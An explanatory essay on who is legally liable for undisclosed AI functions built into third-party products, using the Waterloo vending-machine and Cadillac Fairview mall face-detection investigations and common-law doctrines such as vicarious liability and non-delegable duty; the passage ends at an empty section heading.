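# Who answers for AI functions hidden in third-party products and components

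## What a hidden AI function is and who stands in the supply chain

In late 2023 a vending company installed snack machines at the University of Waterloo in Ontario whose software estimated the age and gender of people nearby. The university did not know this, according to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint PX24-00001* (2025).

A hidden AI function is an AI capability in a product that the organisation using the product was not told about, or was told about only where it could not be expected to notice. The capability may be as modest as counting faces or as significant as scoring job applicants, and it may have been hidden unintentionally. When it causes harm or breaks the law, the organisation facing the injured person may be surprised to learn that it exists.

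Hidden AI functions get into products because firms now build software with AI models rented from other companies. Few organisations can train an advanced model themselves. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes how large cloud companies rent out ready-made models over the internet. Other firms connect these models to their products through an application programming interface, a channel through which one program sends data to another and receives a result. Customers pay by the call, and adding AI to a product now costs little. Smaller customers get a standard contract, and the provider makes few checks, if any, on who the customer is or what it wants the model for.

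### The parties

A foundation model developer trains a large general-purpose AI model that many other products run on. A component supplier makes software, hardware or a model that another firm builds into its product. The vendor supplies that product to the deployer, the organisation that uses it and deals with the people it affects. The affected person, such as a student, patient, tenant or job applicant, is at the end of the chain and usually has a relationship with the deployer but with no one above it. Each step up from the deployer is one tier, so the vendor is at tier one, its suppliers are at tier two, and a foundation model developer may be at tier three or higher.

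*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical case that includes most of these roles. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed" into a company's mental health chatbot. A database supplies the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A rented AI service then causes the harm by classifying this as a mental health crisis. A model with openly available weights writes the reply, and the moment of stress is recorded in a formal report. If the employer bought the chatbot from a software firm, the employer is the deployer and knows that it has a chatbot, but it may not know that another company's classifier decides which of its staff are in crisis.

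Real chains are less tidy than this. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls one organisation "upstream" of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and calls the recipient "downstream". Many firms are both, and some links run in circles, as when data from users goes back to improve the model they are using, so Cen and colleagues prefer to speak of a network. In a typical chain that Cobbe and colleagues draw, a single cloud provider hosts one firm's AI service, supplies an AI service to a second firm, and hosts the finished application. How a service is classified also depends on the observer. In Neumann and Singh's example, a content-moderation service is a complete application to an outside auditor, one component to the developer who plugs it in, and a set of components to the firm that runs it.

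Starting from 36 model developers, Cen and colleagues collected more than 13,000 public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026 and extracted relationships among about 9,700 organisations. They acknowledge that public documents leave out private deals. This is a serious gap for hidden functions, since an ordinary supply contract between two software firms rarely makes the news. A deployer that finds no AI supplier listed for its vendor in the dataset therefore has little evidence that the vendor has none.

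Role names vary between sources. The EU's AI Act calls the developer of an AI system its "provider" and the organisation using the system its "deployer". In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) find this usage unhelpful. They call the organisation at the end of the supply chain a "user" and keep "deployer" for the firms in between that adapt a model to a particular purpose.

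### Five ways of being hidden

The simplest way an AI function stays hidden is that nobody in the supply chain tells the deployer about it, whether in a contract, a manual or a sales meeting. According to the university, this is what happened with the Waterloo machines.

A function can also be mentioned only in a document that the buyer had no reason to read. For example, a housing association might buy a door-entry system whose face matching is mentioned only in a data sheet that the camera module's maker published for engineers. To find the sheet, the association's purchasing officer would have had to learn the make of the camera and then become suspicious of it.

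A product may also contain no AI when it is bought and gain some later. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Salesforce, Google and Microsoft integrated AI across their platforms. Those companies advertised the change, but a smaller vendor that adds automatic ranking to its recruitment software might give it one line in the release notes. The checks the deployer made before signing the contract would not cover the new function.

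Sometimes the deployer knows that a product uses AI but not whose AI it is. Cobbe and colleagues point to exam-proctoring software, sold to universities, that repackages Amazon's face recognition, and to copywriting software that repackages GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. A university may know that the proctoring program compares faces, but unless the vendor names Amazon, it cannot look up how well Amazon's system works on different groups of people, and any bias in that system carries over into the proctoring. The vendor may also replace the model, or the model's developer may update it, and Cobbe and colleagues doubt that customers have the visibility or the capacity to reassess it each time. This is a borderline case of a hidden function, because the deployer did know about the AI. It counts because a replacement model can have abilities and errors that the old one lacked,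 and nobody told the deployer about those.

Finally, the vendor may know as little about a hidden function as the deployer does. The firm operating a language model writes standing instructions for it, known as a system prompt, which users normally do not see. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that every organisation in a supply chain can add its own instructions and can see only those. A component supplier might instruct its model to record the mood of every caller. The vendor whose telephone system contains that component could then assure a clinic, in good faith, that the system does not record callers' moods.

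### Who is liable, and who could have known

Every case of this sort raises two questions. One is who is liable, meaning who must compensate the injured person or answer to a regulator. The other is who could have known that the function was there. The law does not consistently base liability on who could have known. The Ontario commissioner accepted that the university was unaware of the face detection and still found a privacy breach.

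The main remedies also divide into those that address liability and those that address knowledge. A non-delegable duty, which is a duty to see that care is taken whoever does the work, addresses only liability. It can make a deployer liable for a function that the deployer had no means of finding. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and how they depend on each other. An AI inventory is an organisation's or government's register of the AI systems it uses and what it uses them for. Both address knowledge but do not determine who is liable.

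### The accountability horizon

The main obstacle to knowing who is involved is what Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon", the point beyond which an actor in a supply chain cannot see. A firm can generally identify the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the companies those partners deal with, but beyond that it may be unable to tell who handles the data or whose model is in use. This limit of one step, perhaps two, is a rule of thumb, and the distance varies with the firm and the chain. They based their reasoning on how companies build and sell cloud services and did not survey buyers.

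A deployer can see its vendor (tier one) and perhaps the vendor's component supplier (tier two), but not a foundation model at tier three. The model's developer, in turn, does not know which landlords or hospitals will end up relying on it. Judging a risk requires knowing both how the model was developed and what people are using it for. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that often no actor knows enough about both, and they think this makes risk assessment, the standard regulatory remedy, a poor fit for AI supply chains.

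The chain can also change while the product is running. In one example, a service checks a video stream for faces. When it detects one, the image goes to a second company's service, which identifies the person, and then to a third system, which records the person's presence and raises an alert. If no face appears, the later services are not used, so a deployer that tested the product in an empty room would see no trace of them.

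Reed and colleagues list three reasons why the organisation at the end of a supply chain may not know about a risk in what it uses. Its suppliers may know about the risk but not disclose it, most likely for reasons of commercial confidentiality. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from combining two suppliers' technologies, and so not appear until the product is in use. A contract that requires suppliers to disclose what they know would help with the first problem but do little about the other two, because no supplier knows about the risk.

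### The legal vocabulary

English law supplies most of the terms, and other common-law countries use them with local variations.

Negligence is the usual ground for claiming compensation from someone with whom the claimant has no contract. The injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to act as a reasonable person in its place would have, and so caused harm of a foreseeable kind. Because the claim depends on fault, what the defendant knew or ought to have known matters a great deal. A deployer with no reason to suspect a hidden function may therefore have a good defence.

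Strict liability removes that defence. The claimant does not have to prove that anybody was careless, but must still prove the harm, what caused it and, under product liability law, that the product was defective.

Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong because of the relationship between them, typically that of employer and employee. In the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a case about a school swimming lesson, Lord Sumption called it the only true common-law exception to the principle that liability for a civil wrong requires a personal breach of duty. The employer need not have done anything wrong, but somebody must have. Software cannot fill that role, because it is not a legal person. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement that technology barristers drafted on harms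 nobody intended, appeared in July 2026 and deals with the point. As Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, summarise it, an organisation generally cannot be vicariously liable for an AI tool, though it can be for an employee who uses the tool negligently. The statement does not bind any court. It may still carry weight: Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* notes that courts have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. (One of the law firm's own staff sat on the expert group for the new one.)

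Vicarious liability also does not normally cover independent contractors, meaning people or firms who do a job for a client while running their own business. A client who chose the contractor with care is not normally liable for the contractor's negligence. In 2020, claimants suing Barclays Bank argued that recent decisions had replaced this rule with a broader test of what is fair, just and reasonable. The UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed (Redmond and Cross, 2020, *Vicarious Liability for the Torts of an Independent Contractor*), and its summary of the case quotes an earlier judge who called the rule "trite law". The rule gives a deployer an obvious defence, because the vendor and everyone above it in the supply chain are separate businesses. The main way around that defence is the non-delegable duty.

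Recourse is the right of a party that has paid the injured person to recover some or all of the money from others in the chain. Hopkins and colleagues instead use the word to mean halting a harm. Recourse can rest on statute or on a contract, usually through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's loss. In England, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 allows a liable party to claim a share from others liable for the same damage. Recourse does not reduce what the injured person can claim. Lord Blackburn explained in 1881, in a passage that Lord Sumption quotes, that a person under a duty may bargain for an indemnity from a contractor but remains liable to anyone injured by a failure to perform that duty.

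Whether a firm can recover money it has paid out from others in the supply chain depends largely on contracts, and the terms may not match from one tier to the next. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes application developers as a "squeezed middle" because they may be unable to pass their liability to customers on to a foundation model developer. A deployer's contract is with the vendor, and it cannot bring a claim against a tier-three firm it has never heard of.

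## A worked case: face detection in university vending machines

Four companies supplied the snack machines at the University of Waterloo or the software in them, and the university had a contract with only one. In October 2023 it hired Adaria Vending Services to install, stock and maintain 29 machines, which arrived on campus that December. Adaria had bought or leased them from MARS, the confectionery company. MARS had engaged Invenda Group, with which Adaria had no contract, to build them, and Invenda had installed another firm's audience-measurement software. Counting up the supply chain from the university, Adaria was tier one, MARS tier two, Invenda tier three and the software's maker tier four.

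The university learned of the face detection because a machine crashed. In February 2024 an engineering student, Lucas Di Pietro, was walking home when he saw an error message on a machine's screen that named a "FacialRecognition" application. *Meet the students who broke the vending machine story*, Singh's article on the university's website, describes what other students did after Di Pietro posted the message on Reddit. One switched off the lights around a machine, shone a phone torch at a suspicious pinhole to look for a reflection, then taped over the hole to see whether the machine still reacted when someone walked up. Another found Invenda's sales brochures, which described what data the machines could collect. A student publication ran the story, and the international press then covered it. Students complained to the provincial privacy regulator, and the machines were gone by the end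 of March.

### What the software did

John Gayle, who investigated for the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, used manuals that the university gave him to work out how the machines worked. An optical sensor in each machine produced a continuous video stream. Software searched every frame for faces and, when it found one, captured the image and extracted the facial features. It compared these with hundreds of thousands of faces in a software library to estimate the person's age and gender. A parallel process counted people by comparing each frame with the one before and adding anybody new.

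The image of the face stayed in memory for a few milliseconds before the software deleted it. When somebody bought a snack, the machine sent Invenda's cloud service a record containing the time, an age, "Male" or "Female", and the number of people present. According to the university, the software produced no age or gender for at least a fifth of sales. Card payments went through separate software, and the university said nobody could match the two sets of records.

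The software performed face detection, not face recognition, despite the name of the application that crashed. It detected a face and estimated the person's age and gender, but did not try to identify the person.

### Why a few milliseconds counted as collection

The university argued that the sensor's resolution was too low to produce an identifiable image. The sensors captured either 640 by 480 or 1280 by 720 pixels, and Gayle cited forensic and industry sources that put the minimum for identifying a face at about 20 pixels across. His comparison is a little loose because the 640 pixels span the whole scene, not just the face. But the machines were indoors, the cameras were fixed, and people stand close when choosing a snack. The manuals also included a sample input image of photographic quality.

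The university also argued that an image deleted after milliseconds was never "recorded", and that the output was anonymous. Ontario's Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act normally defines personal information as recorded information, but its rules on collection expressly cover unrecorded information too. Gayle concluded that the machines collected a person's facial image once they had captured it and held it long enough to convert it into something else. He found no evidence that anyone kept or used personal information after that, so the breach was limited to the capture.

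Collection can be lawful if it is necessary to run a lawful activity properly. Selling snacks is a lawful activity for a university, but Ontario's courts hold that "necessary" means more than helpful, and a vending machine can sell snacks without information about the buyer's age. By contrast, the same regulator had accepted in 2024 that McMaster University needed audio and video recordings to supervise remote exams. Waterloo had also posted no notice about the cameras. Gayle added that the university could not have given a valid notice, because a notice must state the legal authority for the collection and there was none.

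### The university's defences

The university had not asked for face detection or known about it. It accepted that it was accountable for its service providers, but argued that Adaria was not its service provider for a function that the contract never mentioned. On that view, Gayle should have looked only at how the university chose and managed its vendor. The university also argued that federal commercial privacy law applied instead of the provincial Act, cited Invenda's denial that it collected personal information, and said there was no need to investigate machines it had already removed.

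Gayle rejected these arguments. Adaria was operating on the university's behalf and under its authority, so the university was responsible for personal information that the machines collected, regardless of what it had ordered. The university's lack of knowledge was no excuse for unlawful collection. Gayle attributed that lack of knowledge to the university's failure to look, and so counted it against the university when assessing whether it had taken reasonable measures to protect personal information.

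*Ontario privacy finding* (2025), a post on the Canadian privacy law blog privacylawyer.ca, suggests that the university would probably have avoided direct responsibility if it had only rented out floor space, as it might to a coffee chain with its own loyalty scheme. The Waterloo investigation did not test that idea. If the suggestion is right, a deployer's responsibility can depend on how its lawyers framed the contract, even when the cameras capture the same faces.

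### A sound contract and too few questions

Gayle found the contract's standard privacy clauses reasonable. They gave the university ownership of any personal information and bound Adaria, its agents and its subcontractors to the provincial privacy Act. Adaria had to maintain security controls and destroy the data at the end of the contract, and the university could send in an outside auditor. The clauses failed because both parties believed that card numbers were the only personal information involved.

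Adaria seems to have been as unaware as its customer. The evidence is a certificate in which one of its directors stated that the company held no images, videos or facial recognition data from the machines. Gayle inferred from it that Adaria had not known of the collection. The inference is reasonable but not strong, because the certificate did not address what Adaria knew.

The university's information risk assessment includes a questionnaire on whether a project will use technology such as biometrics or anything with "surveillance capabilities". Staff did not complete one for the vending machines because they expected the machines to handle only payment data. Gayle thought that Adaria's proposal should have made them reconsider. It offered new "intelligent" machines, described Adaria and MARS as partners in testing "product innovations", and enclosed a brochure listing "High Traffic/Dwell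 Time", meaning plenty of people passing and lingering, as a requirement for the machines. He found that an assessment by the university, or by Adaria at the university's request, would likely have uncovered the risk.

privacylawyer.ca objects that this standard relies on hindsight. In 2023 a reasonably careful buyer would not have thought to ask whether a snack machine used biometrics, and the post asks whether every hospital and government office must now take apart whatever it buys. The objection has some force, though Gayle did not fault the university for failing to dismantle a machine. He faulted it for skipping its own questionnaire.

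It is less certain that the questionnaire would have worked. Adaria apparently had nothing to disclose. MARS wrote to the university that the machines had no capability to "capture, retain or transmit imagery", which the manuals contradict. If staff had asked their suppliers whether the machines collected personal information, the suppliers might well have confidently said no. Asking about hardware and functions would have been more likely to work. In its letter, Invenda denied storing or transmitting personal information but openly described "demographic detection software" and an optical sensor. The brochures that the student found described the technology just as openly. But the students had learned Invenda's name from the crashed screen, and the passages that Gayle quotes from Adaria's proposal do not mention Invenda.

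To find out who else was involved, the university told bidders in its request for proposals to describe the role of any agents and subcontractors. Adaria answered that it would use none. Adaria may have regarded MARS as an equipment supplier rather than a subcontractor. If so, its answer was accurate but did not help the university learn who else was involved. A question about who will perform a service does not cover the firms whose software is inside the machine. A component list is meant to identify those firms.

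Even the investigation had trouble identifying those firms. The university gave Gayle the wrong company's name as the maker of the face-detection software, and the regulator published that name in its original report. The company then pointed out that its software was not in the machines. The revised report of 27 August 2025, issued eighteen months after the crash, corrects the technical account and keeps the findings but does not name the real maker. Cobbe and colleagues say a firm can see only one step up the supply chain, perhaps two, and here a regulator that was requesting documents still misidentified the company at tier four.

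The case ended with recommendations that the university review its privacy policies and carry out proper diligence throughout procurement, including risk assessments for "smart" technologies. The university accepted both. Amendments to the Act that took effect on 1 July 2025 make such risk assessments mandatory in similar circumstances.

### The shopping-mall directories

Gayle drew on an earlier case with the same kind of software. In the summer of 2018 Cadillac Fairview, a large property company, ran face analytics through cameras in the touch-screen maps at 12 Canadian shopping malls. Its supplier was Mappedin. The function again came to light through a screen, when a visitor to a Calgary mall photographed a display showing the words "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer" and posted the picture on Reddit. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia privacy commissioners investigated together and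 found that holding a face in memory for milliseconds amounts to collecting it (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited*, 2020). Gayle later adopted this reasoning.

Unlike Waterloo, Cadillac Fairview knew that it had face analytics, because it was running a pilot project to estimate the number, age and gender of its visitors. It told the commissioners that only anonymous estimates remained after processing. But the commissioners' analysts found 5,061,324 numerical representations of faces in Mappedin's database, stored with times and locations. A program called FaceNet had converted each captured face into a string of numbers so that the system could tell apart the people in front of a screen. Mappedin could not explain why it had kept the numbers, because the programmer responsible had left. According to Biometric Update's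 *Canadian shopping mall operator disables biometrics after data protection regulator report*, Cadillac Fairview said it had not known about the database. A deployer can therefore choose a product for its AI and still not know everything the AI does.

The contract between the two companies mentioned webcams but not the analytics. The commissioners nevertheless held Cadillac Fairview responsible for what Mappedin collected on its behalf, and expressly drew no conclusions about Mappedin's own legal obligations. *Cadillac Fairview Collected 5 Million Shoppers’ Images*, the announcement of the result by the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, warns that organisations need controls to know what their service providers are doing "behind the scenes". Cadillac Fairview disputed the findings but had already switched the software off, and it deleted the data it did not need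 for legal purposes. Warburton (2020) reported for Reuters that the company paid no financial penalty.

### Why the shoppers recovered nothing

Shoppers then sought compensation. In *Cleaver v. The Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2025), two of them asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to allow a class action on behalf of everyone who had viewed one of the directories, but Justice Forth refused.

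Much of the difficulty lay in the evidence. The judge admitted the commissioners' report as background but not as proof that its contents were true. The plaintiffs' technical expert had based his first opinion on that report without examining the software, so she gave that opinion little weight. Cadillac Fairview's expert, the computer scientist Richard Zhang, converted 35 photographs of the two plaintiffs into numbers and searched the five million records for the nearest matches. None of the 15 closest matches for Joshua Cleaver came from British Columbia, where he shopped. The closest matches for Curtis Kieres dated from after his visit to Calgary. Zhang concluded that the data could not identify anybody, and the judge found no basis in fact for the claim that the directories had recorded faces or created personal information.

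That seems to contradict the commissioners, and Gayle had to address the conflict in the Waterloo report. He pointed out that Zhang himself had described the software as capturing images of faces, so the judge must have meant that it did not record them permanently. Under Ontario's rules, information can be collected without being recorded. This resolves the conflict over the images, but not whether the stored strings of numbers were personal information, as the commissioners held, or anonymous, as the judge held on the evidence before her.

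The shoppers' negligence claim failed before the judge reached the evidence, because they pleaded distress, humiliation and stress, and Canadian negligence law compensates psychological harm only when it is serious and prolonged. Some of the privacy claims survived that stage, but Ontario's tort of intrusion upon seclusion requires intention or recklessness, and British Columbia's Privacy Act requires a wilful violation. Cadillac Fairview had switched its cameras on deliberately, but a deployer in Waterloo's position, unaware that there was a camera, would be harder to sue on either ground.

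The British Columbia Court of Appeal upheld the refusal on 21 August 2026. Justice Mayer wrote that it was "not apparent that any damage has been occasioned" by the defendants' conduct (Mach 2026, *BCCA*). The court also left in place the ruling that the commissioners' report was hearsay, according to a law firm's summary (Booth 2026, *BC Court Of Appeal*).

In both cases, the regulators held the deployer responsible for its supplier's technology without having to prove that the deployer knew what the technology did or that anyone suffered a loss. The investigations led to recommendations but no payment to the people affected. Anyone who wanted money had to go to court with new evidence of how the software worked, and in British Columbia could not use the regulators' findings as that evidence. Neither investigation made findings against the firms further up the supply chain, although those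 firms had built the function and were the best placed to disclose it.

Damages for this kind of privacy breach are possible in Canada. The Commercial Litigation Blog describes another class action in which the British Columbia Court of Appeal upheld an award of CA$15,000 per person without proof of consequential loss, reasoning that a violation of privacy is a harm even if the victim never learns of it. That reasoning would help people whose faces a hidden camera had captured, but they would still have to show that the violation was wilful. A deployer that had never heard of the camera could argue that it was not.

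## What a non-delegable duty is and when it arises

A person under a non-delegable duty can usually hire someone else to do the work but remains responsible for ensuring that it is done with care. If the contractor is negligent and someone gets hurt, the hirer has breached its own duty, however carefully it chose the contractor. Ontario's privacy regulator reached a similar result under a statute when it held the University of Waterloo responsible for what its vending company's machines collected.

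A claimant relying on a non-delegable duty does not have to prove that the hirer was careless. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3713. Nondelegable Duty* (2025), a standard jury instruction, requires the claimant to prove that the defendant hired a third party to do a job the duty covers, that the third party did something wrong, that the claimant was harmed, and that the third party's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The judge decides whether the duty exists.

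### One brake failure under five rules

In December 1962, Kathleen Maloney was waiting at a traffic light in a left-turn lane in California when Ramona Rath turned in behind her and hit her car. Rath's brakes had failed because a hydraulic hose had ruptured. Peter Evanchik of Pete's Chevron Station had overhauled the brakes about three months earlier and fitted the hose badly, so that it rubbed against the right front wheel. He inspected and repaired the car again two weeks before the crash, after a different collision, but did nothing to the brakes. A mechanic who looked would have noticed the damage, but Mrs Rath was not a mechanic and the brakes had given her no warning.

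These are the facts of *Maloney v. Rath*, a 1968 California Supreme Court case, and they help separate five rules that are easy to confuse. The table shows Mrs Rath's position under each rule, first on the actual facts and then assuming the garage had been careful too and the hose had failed anyway.

| Rule | Garage careless | Garage careful too |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Not liable | Not liable |
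| Negligence in choosing a contractor | Not liable, unless she had reason to doubt the garage | Not liable |
| Vicarious liability | Not liable, unless the mechanic was her employee | Not liable |
| Non-delegable duty | Liable | Not liable |
| Strict liability | Liable | Liable |

A hirer who is negligent in choosing a contractor is personally at fault. The Minnesota Supreme Court quotes the usual American wording, under which a hirer must take reasonable care "to employ a competent and careful contractor". Mrs Rath seems to have had no reason to distrust her garage. But a deployer that bought from a vendor with a known record of concealing dangerous features could be liable on this basis, even if it owed no non-delegable duty.

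Vicarious liability and the non-delegable duty often lead to the same payment, but for different reasons, as Lady Hale explained in the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland* case. An employer is vicariously liable because its employee broke a duty to the claimant while going about the employer's business. Under a non-delegable duty, the defendant has broken its own duty without being at fault, because the duty was to see that whoever did the job did it properly. American courts often treat both as vicarious liability, but the distinction can matter. Lord Browne-Wilkinson suggested in 1995 that a hospital could be liable for a staff member's careless act even if the staff member personally owed the patient no duty. If that is right, a claimant may not have to show that a distant contractor owed them a duty.

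Lawyers disagree about whether this is strict liability. Foster (2026), writing about Australian law, says it is, while Low (2015), in *Non-delegable Duty of Care*, a commentary on *Woodland*, says it is not. They differ mostly because they are looking at different people's fault. The hirer may be blameless, but someone the hirer entrusted with the job must have been careless.

The California Supreme Court's *Clark v. Dziabas* (1968), decided on the same day as Mrs Rath's case, shows why this matters. Dziabas's brakes failed because a shock absorber had rubbed against a soldered hydraulic line. An expert called the soldering "very amateurish", but two businesses had worked on the brakes and nobody knew who had done the soldering or when. The court gave Dziabas the chance to prove that the defect was already there when he bought the car and that a reasonable inspection afterwards would not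 have found it. If he proved both, he would not have broken his duty, though the same proof would not have helped him under strict liability. Dziabas had the burden of proof because the bad brakes violated California's Vehicle Code, which raised a presumption of negligence. Without such a presumption, the claimant has to prove that the contractor was careless.

### Why Mrs Rath had to pay

Mrs Rath had rebutted the presumption as to her own conduct, and she won at trial. On appeal, Maloney asked the court to change the law by imposing either strict liability for brake failures or a non-delegable duty to maintain brakes.

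Chief Justice Traynor acknowledged growing dissatisfaction with negligence law for car accidents, but he refused to adopt strict liability. The case before him was unusually simple, and he worried about more complicated ones. Suppose one car's brakes fail and the brake light on the car ahead is also broken. A working light would have given the driver behind time to pull the handbrake. Or suppose a pedestrian trips on a defective pavement, and a driver crosses the centre line and hits a speeding car. Traynor asked who would be strictly liable to whom. Negligence law has familiar rules for dividing such losses. Strict liability would need new ones, and settling claims would be chaotic until courts had worked them out case by case. He thought only the legislature could avoid this, by enacting a complete compensation scheme.

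A non-delegable duty was a smaller step because the claimant still had to prove that somebody was negligent. Traynor's reasons for making Mrs Rath bear the loss were practical. She benefited most from the car. She chose the garage, and she could have insisted on one with money and demanded an indemnity from it. Liability insurance is a proper cost of driving, and the public has a strong interest in working brakes. The court ordered a new trial on damages only, with one judge dissenting.

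Berman (1969), in *Torts*, a note in the *San Diego Law Review*, concluded that the statutes and precedents Traynor relied on did not support the result. Some of the precedents concerned dangerous activities such as loading propane and spraying poison, which need special precautions, whereas brake repair is routine. Others concerned public bodies and landowners, who have a special relationship to the public that a private motorist lacks. Berman still thought the outcome socially desirable, since many drivers had insurance and a small rise in premiums would pay for large recoveries. He expected the duty to extend to lights, horns and steering, and thought the real test would be how many injuries an activity caused and whether people generally insured against them.

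### The swimming lesson in *Woodland*

On 5 July 2000 a ten-year-old girl got into difficulties during a school swimming lesson in Basildon, Essex. She was "hanging vertically in the water" when someone noticed, and she suffered a serious brain injury. Neither the swimming teacher nor the lifeguard worked for the council that ran the school. Beryl Stopford, who traded as Direct Swimming Services, had supplied them under a contract. Two lower courts struck out the claim that the council owed the girl a non-delegable duty, but the UK Supreme Court unanimously restored it in 2013. There had been no trial, so the judges decided only what duty the council owed on the facts alleged. The case went back to the High Court to decide whether anyone had been negligent.

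Lord Sumption divided the existing cases into two classes. One consists of hazardous work, such as a contractor's creation of a danger on a public road. He called this class "anomalous" and thought that many of its distinctions between ordinary and extraordinary hazards were arbitrary. He did not need to resolve them, because teaching children to swim is not an extraordinary hazard. The other class depends on a relationship that existed before the accident, as between a hospital and its patient. From that relationship comes a positive duty to protect the person, which stays with the defendant even when somebody else does the work. Leaving the hazard cases aside, he identified five defining features:

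1. The claimant is a patient or a child, or is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection for some other reason. Prisoners and care-home residents are likely examples.
2. An existing relationship places the claimant in the defendant's custody, charge or care, and implies that the defendant has taken on a positive duty to protect them. A duty merely to avoid injuring people is not enough.
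3. The claimant has no control over whether the defendant uses its own staff or outsiders.
4. The defendant has delegated a function that is an integral part of its duty, and the third party exercises the defendant's care of the claimant, and the control that goes with it, while performing that function.
5. The third party was negligent in performing that very function, and not in some collateral matter.

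The alleged facts of the swimming lesson fitted all five. The lesson took place in school hours as part of the school's teaching, and the council had handed Stopford's staff both the teaching and the control of the child.

The relevant control is control over the claimant. One earlier judgment had suggested that the defendant must control the place where the injury happens, but Lord Sumption disagreed. He wrote that a defendant under this kind of duty is liable "in spite of the fact that he may have none". A deployer that owes the duty therefore cannot escape liability simply by showing that it had no power over its contractor's methods.

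He was more concerned about how far such duties might spread. They conflict with the principle that negligence depends on fault, and he thought the main problem was "to prevent the exception from eating up the rule". High risk is not enough to create such a duty, because ordinary negligence law already requires more care as the risk rises. The defendant must also have undertaken to perform the function, not just to arrange it. He therefore approved a decision that an education authority was not liable for a negligent taxi firm, because the authority's duty was only to arrange and pay for children's transport. He also approved a decision that a hospital was not liable for an outside laboratory's analysis of a tissue sample, because the hospital was not treating the patient.

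Lady Hale agreed, and considered whether an ordinary person would find the result sensible. She imagined three ten-year-olds, each injured through carelessness in a school swimming lesson. Amelia's parents pay for an independent school, so she can rely on a contract. Belinda's lessons come from the local authority's own employees, for whom it is vicariously liable. Clara attends a small state-funded school that has hired a contractor, and without a non-delegable duty she cannot sue her school. All three girls must attend school and obey the staff, and they have no say in who teaches them to swim. Lady Hale saw no good reason why only Clara should be left without a claim against those responsible for her schooling.

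Low doubts that the judgment made non-delegable duties more common. The features are hard to satisfy, and if courts also apply them to older categories, these duties may even cover fewer cases than before. He cites a Singapore court that applied the features after an employee of the National University of Singapore drowned in the university's pool. Most of the features were missing, so the university could delegate its duty to provide qualified lifeguards.

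However, English courts have applied the test generously to patients. The Quarterly Medical Law Review's *Hughes v Rattan* (2022) reports that the Court of Appeal held the owner of a dental practice liable for self-employed dentists, although he was not vicariously liable for them. According to Old Square Chambers, the court treated anyone receiving dental treatment as a patient under the first feature, without requiring any extra vulnerability.

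The High Court of Australia recently extended non-delegable duties to intentional wrongs. In *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church for the Diocese* (2026), a man whom a priest had abused as a child in 1969 sued the diocese. The court overturned an earlier decision that had excluded such wrongs and held the diocese liable, by five judges to two according to Colin Biggers & Paisley (2026). Six of the seven agreed that the duty-holder must have undertaken the "care, supervision or control" of another's person or property, or be in a position that carries a comparable responsibility. The ruling might help someone injured because a contractor deliberately concealed a software function, though the facts of the case were very different.

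### The American categories

American courts usually start from the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, an independent legal organisation. Its second edition states the rule that a hirer is not liable for an independent contractor's acts, then lists about twenty exceptions, by the Maryland Courts' count. In *Kleeman v. Rheingold* (1993), the New York Court of Appeals sorted these into three groups: the hirer's own negligence in selecting, instructing or supervising the contractor; work that is inherently dangerous; and specific non-delegable duties. The court noted that the first group may not be a true exception, since the hirer is then liable for its own mistake.

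Non-delegable duties have many sources. Under section 424, if a statute or regulation requires a person to provide particular safeguards, that person is liable if their contractor fails to provide them. Traynor relied on that section in Mrs Rath's case. He also listed other existing California duties, including a landowner's duty to keep property reasonably safe, a general contractor's duty to construct a building safely, and duties attached to a public franchise.

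The rule on dangerous work is a poor fit for hidden AI functions. Section 427 covers special dangers that the hirer "knows or has reason to know" are part of the work, and a deployer can hardly foresee dangers in a function it has no reason to suspect. Courts also interpret the rule narrowly. In the New York Appellate Division's *Deitrich v Binghamton Road Electric, LLC* (2026), a dealer hired a haulier to deliver a 14-by-20-foot shed, which hit and severely injured a construction worker at the roadside. Although the load needed a special permit, the majority held that the work was not inherently dangerous, because a careful driver could have done it safely. The permit rules set a standard for the haulier but created no non-delegable duty for the dealer. The dealer's owner had testified that he did not really know whether the haulier was safe, but the majority said this could support only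 a separate claim for negligent hiring, which the worker had not made.

It is less clear how courts decide which other duties are non-delegable. In *Kleeman*, a lawyer gave the papers for a client's malpractice suit against a doctor to a process-serving agency two days before the deadline for suing. The agency's server gave them to the doctor's secretary instead of the doctor, and the client lost her chance to sue. The court held that the lawyer could not delegate the duty to take care in serving the papers. It admitted that there are "no clearly defined criteria" for such duties and that the answer depends on policy. Courts usually ask whether the responsibility is so important to the community that the hirer should not be able to transfer it. The judges also considered clients' reasonable expectations and lawyers' state-granted monopoly on legal practice. One judge agreed with the outcome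 but feared that the reasoning would extend to every specialist a lawyer hires.

The client in *Kleeman* had lost a lawsuit and suffered no new physical injury, so the case is useful to people whom software has harmed financially. According to the American Law Institute's announcement, *Torts* (2025), the Institute approved a new part of its third Restatement in May 2025. The announcement's contents list includes one section on non-delegable duties that involve physical harm and another on those that do not. Courts may already cite the approved draft as the Institute's position.

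### The case for the duty and the main objection

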